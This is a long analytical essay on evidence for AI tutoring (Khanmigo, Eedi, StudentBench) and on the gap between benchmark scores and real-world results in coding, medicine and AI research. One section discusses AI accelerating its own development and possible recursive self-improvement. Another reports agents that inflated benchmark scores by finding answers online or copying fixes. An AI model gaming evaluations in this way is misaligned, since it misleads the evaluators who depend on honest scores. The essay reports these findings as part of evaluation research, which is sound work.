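| Extra stories read per week | 0.20 (71% more) | 0.92 (80% more) |

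The software's provider recommends using it for at least 30 minutes a week. Human support raised the number of stories read by 71 to 80 percent, but it added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole program in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. Reading scores did not improve significantly in either district, and both estimates were slightly negative.

These trials provide little evidence about whether the AI can teach reading, because the samples were small and no realistic reading program would produce a measurable gain from an extra hour and a half. They show that scheduling time is not enough by itself to ensure much practice. The Tennessee sessions produced far more practice, perhaps because the software was the main activity of an established class.

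As in many such programs, the children who used the reading tutor tended to be stronger readers already and were less likely to receive special education services.

### The 5 percent problem

Low use is an old problem in educational software, and companies' own reports often obscure it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, published in Education Next, cites a Khan Academy study of 99 school districts. The study reported an effect size of 0.26 for students who used the program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 percent of students used it that much. Reports on DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL gave effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.22 for recommended use, and Holt writes that few students reached that level.

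If the 0.26 were entirely caused by the software and nobody else gained anything, the average effect across all students would be

0.26 × 0.047 = 0.012

Even that may be too high, because heavy users are often ahead to begin with. However, other students may have gained a little from lighter use. A district that buys accounts for everyone will get much less than 0.26.

The share of students who use a tutor enough also depends on how "enough" is defined. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle school students in Arizona in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could get help by typing, drawing or speaking. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, though this correlation doesn't show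 that Goblins caused the difference. By the two-problem measure, Goblins largely avoided the 5 percent problem, but only 6 percent of students used it for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation.

In Tennessee, compulsory sessions largely solved the problem of getting students to practice, but students ignored the software's tutor while doing the exercises.

### Khan Academy's reassessment and redesign

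Sal Khan predicted in 2023 that AI tutoring would transform education. In an April 2026 interview with the education news outlet Chalkbeat, he said that Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for many students. The Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* reports that he compared it to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for students to ask for help, which only a few will do.

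In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer took the interview as the end of the industry's hope for software that tutors as well as people do. Khan replied in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that only the first version had fallen short. He wrote that the tutor worked as designed for students who engaged with it, probing their reasoning and challenging their mistakes. That describes the quality of the tutor's replies, but a student can get an excellent reply and learn nothing from it.

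The new version puts Khanmigo inside the exercises. If a student asks for help before trying a problem, she gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. If she gets the problem wrong, the tutor appears automatically and offers to work through it with her. Khan also told Barshay that he plans to let a problem redone with Khanmigo's help count toward the correct answers a student needs.

This last change addresses a weakness in the old design, which gave students little reason to talk to a tutor, however good, once they had got a problem wrong. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a student demands the answer, saying he has already got the problem wrong and gains nothing by doing it again.

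Khan Academy planned to give the redesigned version to all its partner districts in the 2026–27 school year. This may help students, but it would make the change harder to evaluate, because no partner district would still have the old version for comparison.

### Too little use or too little help?

The Tennessee results may mean that Khanmigo's help works well but students had too little of it. They may instead mean that its help adds little to well-chosen practice, so that students would have learned about as much even if they had used it constantly.

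The trial could not have distinguished these possibilities, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the tutor would add 0.20 standard deviations a year if students used it after every mistake, and that its benefit is proportional to use. If they use it after 17 percent of their mistakes, it adds

0.20 × 0.17 = 0.03

The trial could not have detected an effect that small with a standard error of 0.041, even if the comparison group had used Khan Academy without the tutor. The tutor would have had to add at least 0.115 for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its contribution. At 17 percent use, that implies an effect of about 0.68 with full use, well above the average effect of human tutoring.

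The best evidence that the help itself works comes from experiments in which software starts the conversation. In Eedi's first trial, students who chatted with a supervised AI tutor after a mistake did better on the next topic than those who read a written hint. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in the same Tennessee district, with more than 6,000 students and a practice program called NUMI. The researchers randomly assigned students to get help from an AI tutor or ordinary software. According to FutureEd, students without AI could see a worked example after a mistake, while the AI tutor guided the others through the problem and responded to their work.

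They also randomly assigned some students to "mastery" practice, which required three correct answers in a row. When everyone took another test a week later, mastery practice alone had not improved scores. Combining it with the AI tutor produced the most encouraging results, but Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the gains as marginally significant and concentrated in material that students had already practised. The tutor may therefore help when students work with it, but the lasting benefit looks modest so far.

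Low use is also related to the quality of the help. Many Tennessee students first tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely gave up on it when it asked questions instead. Giving them the answers might have increased use and reduced learning, as ordinary GPT-4 did in Turkey. But a tutor has to make the effort seem worthwhile, and Khanmigo evidently didn't for most students. Greater access can also do harm. Barshay describes another 2025 experiment in which 15 of 30 professors at the University of Maryland, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses, and students' engagement and grades suffered.

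Low use probably explains why the tutor made no visible difference in Tennessee, but the evidence that much heavier use would produce a large gain is still weak.

### The experiment that would separate the two

A better experiment would give everyone the same Khan Academy exercises for the same number of minutes and randomly assign students to one of three groups:

| Group | Help after a mistake |
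|---|---|
| Practice only | Written hints and worked examples |
| Optional tutor | The same, plus an AI tutor that students can open |
| Built-in tutor | The AI tutor opens, and students must work through the mistake with it |

After a full school year, all the students would take an independent test without help. If the third group used the tutor far more than the second and scored higher than both other groups, low use was the problem. If it used the tutor far more but scored no higher than the practice-only group, the help adds little. The experiment would not settle the question if students in the third group just clicked through the conversation, so the researchers would need message records like those from Tennessee.

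Total time must be equal across groups, because a conversation takes time that students could spend on more problems. Each group would need about 800 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, assuming students are assigned individually and earlier scores explain half the variation in results. Khan Academy lets schools turn Khanmigo off, so a practice-only group should be feasible.

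Eedi's second trial, described in *Launched*, comes close to this design. It has 1,525 students in ten UK secondary schools, more than nine times as many as the first. Students who get a question wrong receive either prepared videos and practice questions, a conversation with a human tutor, or a conversation with one of two versions of an AI tutor. One version has information about the current problem only, and the other also has the student's history. Students don't have to ask for help, and the main outcome is an independent test, STAR Maths.

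Eedi promised results in summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. It advertises an effect of 0.30, but that figure comes from a separate two-year trial of its mathematics platform, not of the AI tutor.

The results may be less decisive than readers would expect from the number of students. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the researchers planned for 1,200 students and expected only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two AI versions. As in the first trial, human tutors check every AI message before the student sees it.

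A third Eedi trial, in the 2026–27 school year, will be much larger, with about 236 classes and 5,900 students, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*. The AEA RCT Registry's *Bridging the Gap* says the program includes AI conversations after mistakes, live human tutors on request and advice emails for teachers, so the trial, like the Tennessee one, will measure the combined effect of several kinds of support.

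## 2025 and 2026: benchmark scores and results with people

Developers can grade an AI tutor's replies in days, while a trial in schools usually takes a year or more. If the grades predicted how much students learn, many trials would be unnecessary. Software, medicine and AI research now also have both scores for AI systems and some measurements of results in use, so researchers can check how well the scores predict those results.

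### How benchmarks grade a tutor's replies

Most teaching benchmarks start from a written exchange in which a student has made a mistake. The AI system writes the tutor's next reply, and a grader marks it. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a good reply identifies the mistake, locates it, guides the student without revealing the answer, and gives her something to do next. Suppose she has turned 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20. Replying "x is 6" would give the answer away, while "Look at your first line again. Does the 3 multiply the 2 as well?" would probably do well on all four.

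*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark with eight criteria, including tone and coherence. Human graders found that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, was good at spotting mistakes but revealed the answer about 47 percent of the time.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily get better marks for teaching. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) compared three models, and the smallest got the highest marks. Graders passed 68 percent of its responses to students' errors, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o. Each figure had a margin of error of more than ten points, so the small model may not have been better. It also often ignored instructions about format, which would be inconvenient in a real product.

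Human grading is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes KMP-Bench, in which a model compares each reply with a reference reply and is told to favour whichever better supports learning. No student is involved, so the model has to guess which reply that is. Model judges also don't always agree with people. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* cites a test on MRBench in which one judge model's marks correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human marks.

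Even if a judge agreed perfectly with the human graders, its scores could not show whether students learn more from the replies it rates higher. There was little data on this until 2026.

### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tutors on real students. The researchers invited about 70,000 students from the careers platform Handshake, whose AI division funded the work, and paid those who took part $50 a session. Each student answered 27 new questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. After reviewing their mistakes for five minutes, students spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. They then took a second 27-question test without help.

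The results cover 2,383 people, some of whom did both subjects. There were 2,139 sessions with AI tutors, 140 with human tutors and 190 with no tutoring.

Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those without tutoring (95 percent interval 4.08 to 8.21), which is between one and two extra correct answers. Scores on the first test had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the effect size was about 0.3 standard deviations.

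That is a large effect for one hour, but the study's design favoured one. The comparison students had no teaching beyond the review of their mistakes. The tutors planned their lessons from each student's mistakes on the first test, and each question on the second test matched one on the first in subtopic, format and difficulty. Students also took the second test straight after the lesson. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group of students practising GRE problems on their own, so the study can't show how much the tutor added to an hour of practice.

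#### What "equivalent" means

Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 percent interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues call the two groups' gains equivalent because the whole interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. They set that margin at a quarter of the standard deviation of students' gains, a common convention.

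The margin is generous in this case, because 4.09 points is two-thirds of the AI tutors' entire effect. The human tutors added 7.04 points over no tutoring. A tutor that added only

7.04 − 4.09 = 2.95

points would be at the edge of "equivalent", despite being less than half as effective. The interval is better evidence than the label. At its lower end, the AI tutors fell 2.18 points short, which is about a third of what the human tutors added.

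The comparison also included only nine human tutors per subject, and 102 of the 140 sessions belonged to one cluster linked by shared tutors or students. The AI tutors were slightly ahead in mathematics and 2.19 points behind in verbal reasoning, where the test did not establish equivalence. A simpler analysis that grouped sessions by tutor did not establish equivalence in either subject. But when the researchers removed students who had taken both subjects, the overall difference fell to almost zero. The AI tutors probably taught mathematics about as well as experienced human tutors did, and may have been a little worse at teaching verbal reasoning.

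These students were also paid to stay for the hour, so the study avoided the low use that limited Khanmigo in Tennessee. The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions in which students barely took part, but restoring nearly all of them changed the difference between AI and human tutors by only 0.15 points.

### Did the best-rated tutors teach the most?

StudentBench also includes ratings of the same AI tutors. A separate group of 51 expert tutors compared pairs of lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written each. The researchers also searched the transcripts for six recommended teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Anthropic's Opus models did well on all of these measures.

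The table gives the behaviour score and the adjusted learning gain for six of the tutors. The behaviour score is the average of the rates reported for the six behaviours.

| Tutor | Recommended behaviours | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 |
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |

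Opus 5 had the highest behaviour score and was among the experts' favourites, but its students' gains ranked tenth among the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects. The human tutors had the lowest behaviour score, yet only three AI tutors had students who gained more. Part of this mismatch may arise because the humans spoke, while the researchers' rules may suit typed chat better. But even among the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between behaviour score and learning gain was almost exactly zero.

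These results don't show that the ratings are worthless, because there may have been no real differences between tutors for the ratings to predict. Each tutor's average gain had a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all 12 had taught equally well, chance alone would typically have put about 3.9 points between the highest and lowest average gains, which matches the actual gap of 3.9 points.

The tutors may still have differed by an amount too small for the study to detect. With these standard errors, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two given tutors only if the true gap was at least about 4.8 points, more than three-quarters of the benefit of AI tutoring. So even with more than 2,000 student sessions, the study could not show whether the clear differences experts found between the tutors mattered in practice.

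The same caution applies to the study's most striking result, that Gemma 4 31B, a cheap model with freely downloadable weights, matched human experts. An hour with it cost about 7 cents in computing, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro and a reference price of $75 for a human. Gemma's students gained 1.09 points less than those with human tutors. The interval for that difference runs from 3.93 points less to 1.75 points more, which only just fits inside the 4.09-point margin. Six of the 12 AI tutors passed this test, and the researchers did not correct for having run it 12 times.

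Model strength may have helped slightly. Students tended to gain more with more expensive models (rank correlation 0.38), but with only 12 tutors this could easily be chance. The difference may have been small partly because GRE mathematics goes no further than high school algebra, which all these models can handle most of the time, so the strongest had little chance to use their extra ability. Students taught by GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11 percent of the answers to its mathematics problems, the highest rate for any tutor, but still gained 13.0 points.

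### Developers working with AI

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most closely watched software benchmarks, tests AI systems on 500 real bugs from twelve popular Python projects. The system gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and its fix counts as correct if the code then passes a set of automated tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that most of the bugs are simple.

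In early 2025, the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of these problems without help. Someone who took that as a forecast would have expected the models to save programmers a lot of time. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saved time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which AI was allowed.

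Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The developers knew their code very well and worked on large projects with high standards, so the result doesn't apply to all programmers. But it shows that both the benchmark and the developers' own impressions were poor guides to this kind of work.

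#### Why METR had to change the experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

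METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

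Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of 50 percent. But if she submits only the first eight, the researchers compare 40 hours with 36 and find a saving of 10 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Time became harder to measure, since a developer running several AI agents might do one task while waiting for another. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI.

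Each obvious fix would create another problem. METR could assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the work would no longer reflect what they choose for themselves. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even more people would refuse to take part. It is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data and found time savings of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, though its author deliberately chose some assumptions that favour AI.

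Benchmark scores rose a lot between the two experiments, and the results with developers improved too. The scores therefore seem to have matched the direction of change, but they were little help in predicting whether a given developer would save or lose time.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

One reason for the gap is that software maintainers want code that not only passes automated tests but is also readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

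Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore scaled the AI results against that figure. If maintainers would accept 34 percent of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is

34 / 68 = 50 percent

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the bug.

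The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but that pattern nearly disappeared when it looked only at the strongest model of each period.

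A better benchmark can close some of the gap. Cognition built FrontierCode with more than 20 maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, according to AI Beat (2026). It aims to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's code change. On the second version, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This score should be a better guide to whether a project can use the code, but it doesn't measure how much time the model saves a developer.

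### Medical cases and members of the public

The contrast is sharper in medicine, where an AI system can now do better than doctors in simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study in *Science* of the system MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through the same cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
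|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials for the hard cases, which made the comparison fairly demanding. The test was also more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system had to work out what to ask.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some people used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever source they would normally use at home.

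| | Chatbots alone | People with the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots did no better than the comparison group on either measure. When tested alone, the chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition, but the people using them did so only a little more than a third as often.

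Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms that mattered. More occurred because the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and the person did not pick it from the suggestions. Neither can happen when researchers give a model the complete written scenario and mark its answer directly.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than real ones, so the simulation did not reveal the problem. This matters for the Microsoft study, which also provided case information on request, because a real patient may misunderstand the question or forget when the pain began.

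The two studies are compatible because MAI-DxO did the work of a doctor, while Bean's participants made the decision themselves with a chatbot's help. Those chatbots were also from 2024. A system that asks good questions, as MAI-DxO had to, might recover many of the symptoms that people leave out, but it would still need to persuade them to act on the right diagnosis. Microsoft's result is good evidence that the system can diagnose well from accurate information, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the public used it at home.

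### The speed of AI research

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so their work is another place to compare what AI can do with what an organisation gets from it. AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

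Writing code is only part of research, so even a huge saving there may have a limited effect. Suppose a team spends half its time on code and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes

50 / 10 + 50 = 55 days

so the team works 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, it would still only double its speed. Readers make a similar calculation in the discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa on how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, adds that cheap code encourages people to write a lot of code of very little value. On its blog, one writer guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

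A month after Google's report, METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

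METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Taken at face value, this would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

This is much better evidence than a company's own impression. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how its staff used the models, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately, and Becker's developers had indeed estimated them wrongly.

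But it is a before-and-after comparison of one company, with no comparison group. Anthropic changed many things in that period besides its use of AI, as schools often do when they adopt tutoring software. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies'.

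METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgment about the cause.

The outcome is a collection of benchmark scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR found that AI has helped Anthropic produce higher-scoring models sooner. The studies of developers and patients are a reason not to assume that the models became more useful at the same rate. News reports left out the limit to benchmark scores. In its summary, AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

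The benchmark score may be close to what matters, though, for judging the risk from AI that speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is based on about a year of faster progress, so it could easily be wrong in either direction.

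Google DeepMind has since changed its account. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have started to make a measurable difference after the October report, or he may have been describing help that was real but too small to alter the trend in the index. The October report is stronger evidence for the period it covers because it rested on a measured trend, while the interview is an executive's view of the causes.

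The evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, probably caused mainly by AI, but its size is uncertain. Google's experience shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without seeing such an acceleration.

### Where capability goes straight into results

In some work, an AI system's success on a task is itself the result people wanted. Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest example. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program checks that every step follows logically from earlier steps. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the author is unreliable or nobody understood the argument.

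On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version existed the next day, as OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, in which Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the project exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

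The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, some of which Claude first had to repair. In one case, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A maintainer can rely on that guarantee even if they might reject Claude's programming style.

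Some results can be checked without a formal proof. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic explained that the unexplained "seed" numbers behind some American cryptography standards came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, could rerun the calculation and get the same numbers.

These cases differ from the earlier ones in two ways. First, the AI's output has value without anyone having to act on it, so the result doesn't depend on a patient mentioning every symptom or a student using a hint. Second, the check covers everything people wanted. SWE-bench Verified also has an automatic check, and a bug fix doesn't depend on a user's cooperation, but the tests cover only part of what a maintainer cares about. About half of the code that passed the tests fell short on something they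 didn't cover.

Both conditions can be hard to meet even in mathematics. Someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Likewise, a maintainer can't tell from a guarantee about memory errors whether the program does its job.

People also disagree about what mathematics should produce. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. A checked proof immediately establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to study the proof to understand why, and how much they learn depends on them as well as on the AI.

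## How the tutoring record should shape AI evaluations

A medical chatbot, a coding tool or an AI tutor can fail in the same ways as older tutoring software, and the rules that education researchers learned from disappointing trials apply fairly well to evaluating them. That history is of little use for evaluating a computer-checked proof.

### How far the comparison holds

Most causes of inflated tutoring results have a counterpart in AI evaluation, though some of the matches are loose.

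| Source of inflation in tutoring studies | Counterpart in AI evaluation | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A test that closely matches the program | A benchmark that developers tune their models for | A model may have seen the exact questions in training, which rarely happens to students |
| A comparison group with little help | A comparison with no AI, or with last year's model | Free chatbots keep improving, so the comparison goes out of date faster |
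| Results for active users only | A benchmark score, which involves no users | Software that runs by itself has no non-users to leave out |
| Developers on hand to fix problems | Engineers who tune the instructions, tools and number of attempts | A company can ship the tuned version to every customer, but can't send everyone a coach |
| A test taken with the tool open | A grade for work that a person and an AI produced together | This is harmless if the person will always have the tool |
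| Publishing only good results | Announcing a model with the benchmarks that flatter it | Outsiders can often rerun a benchmark in days |

Errors in the tutoring record mostly made results look too good, but a benchmark score can also easily be too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples of inflated and understated scores from AI agents' step-by-step records. Some agents scored well because they found the answers online or copied a fix from a project's history. Others failed because a tool was missing or the marking was wrong. On CORE-Bench, an overly strict marking rule understated Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17 percent. On a simulated airline help desk, faulty and ambiguous tasks understated by nearly 50 percent how often leading agents could succeed on all five of five attempts.

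### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

The old argument about local and standardized tests was about what a score measures, and researchers now ask the same question about benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, 53 percent came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. One of the review's examples is a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

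*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly. But among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks scored by a language model produced especially similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure.

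BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test would. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get this wrong because of prejudice or bad reasoning.

The comparison with tutoring is imperfect here too. Ma and colleagues found almost the same effects on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, so test format seems to matter more for models than it did for students. Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into broad subjects themselves, and general ability may drive many of the rankings at once. Their study compares benchmarks only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict usefulness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes that relationship as still relatively unmapped.

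### Rules for trials with people

Someone other than the developer should write the main test, because the tutoring record shows a gap between results on local and standardized tests. When evaluators test a model alone, the equivalent is a set of questions that no developer has seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the American standards agency, has started a program of this kind. Hiding the questions prevents memorization but doesn't make them resemble the work people do. An outsider may also write a test so broad that it misses a real but narrow gain, so evaluators should usually report results from the developer's test too.

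The comparison group should keep the tools it would otherwise have. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how language models affect human performance for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI assistants, so the measured effect of an assistant depends on which older tools the comparison group keeps. Another expected more cheating by the comparison group than in a drug trial, because a patient who isn't given the drug probably can't get it, while anyone can open a chatbot.

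Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, largely prevented such cheating. They tested whether AI helps novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use leading language models. The researchers supplied the laptops and blocked AI for the comparison group, and only 4 of its 76 members later reported using any. Such strict control makes the study less realistic, because a company whose staff already use chatbots learns little from a comparison with people who have none.

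The main result should cover everyone who was offered the system, and results for regular users should come second. In Hong's trial, 68.8 percent of the people assigned to AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). Reporting only the regular attenders would have replaced a borderline result with a significant one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also puts the result for everyone first. This rule obliges researchers to account for people who drop out. The result for regular users is still worth reporting because the average may hide a large benefit to a few keen users.

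#### Usage records

When a trial finds no effect, the product's defenders often reply that participants used it badly. They may be right, and only usage records can settle it. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, the records showed that students rarely asked the tutor for help. In Hong's study, by contrast, participants with AI clearly tried to use it, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong in a harder task that required analysing genetic sequences.

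Records provide only limited evidence of cause. Heavier AI users in Hong's trial were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and heavy users differ from light users in other ways. Reading the records is also slow and raises privacy problems. An AI agent working alone can take thousands of steps on one task, so evaluators often have another model read them, and then someone has to check that model's work.

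#### Learning and memory

If a developer claims that people learn from a product, researchers should test its users without it some weeks later. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this a requirement for evaluating generative AI. The paper discusses 28 cases in which systems scored well but had poor results in use, including programming tools that may erode skills. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases to illustrate failures, so they show how such gaps arise but not how common they are.

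They define a system's usefulness as the change in what a person can do:

usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before

On its own, this subtraction would credit the AI with everything a student learned that term from teachers, books and friends. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with the person's unassisted ability on the same date, which in practice requires a randomly chosen comparison group.

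A delayed test takes time and loses participants. It is also unnecessary for some products. For example, a clerk who will always have a translation tool may not need to learn the language.

#### Registration and precision

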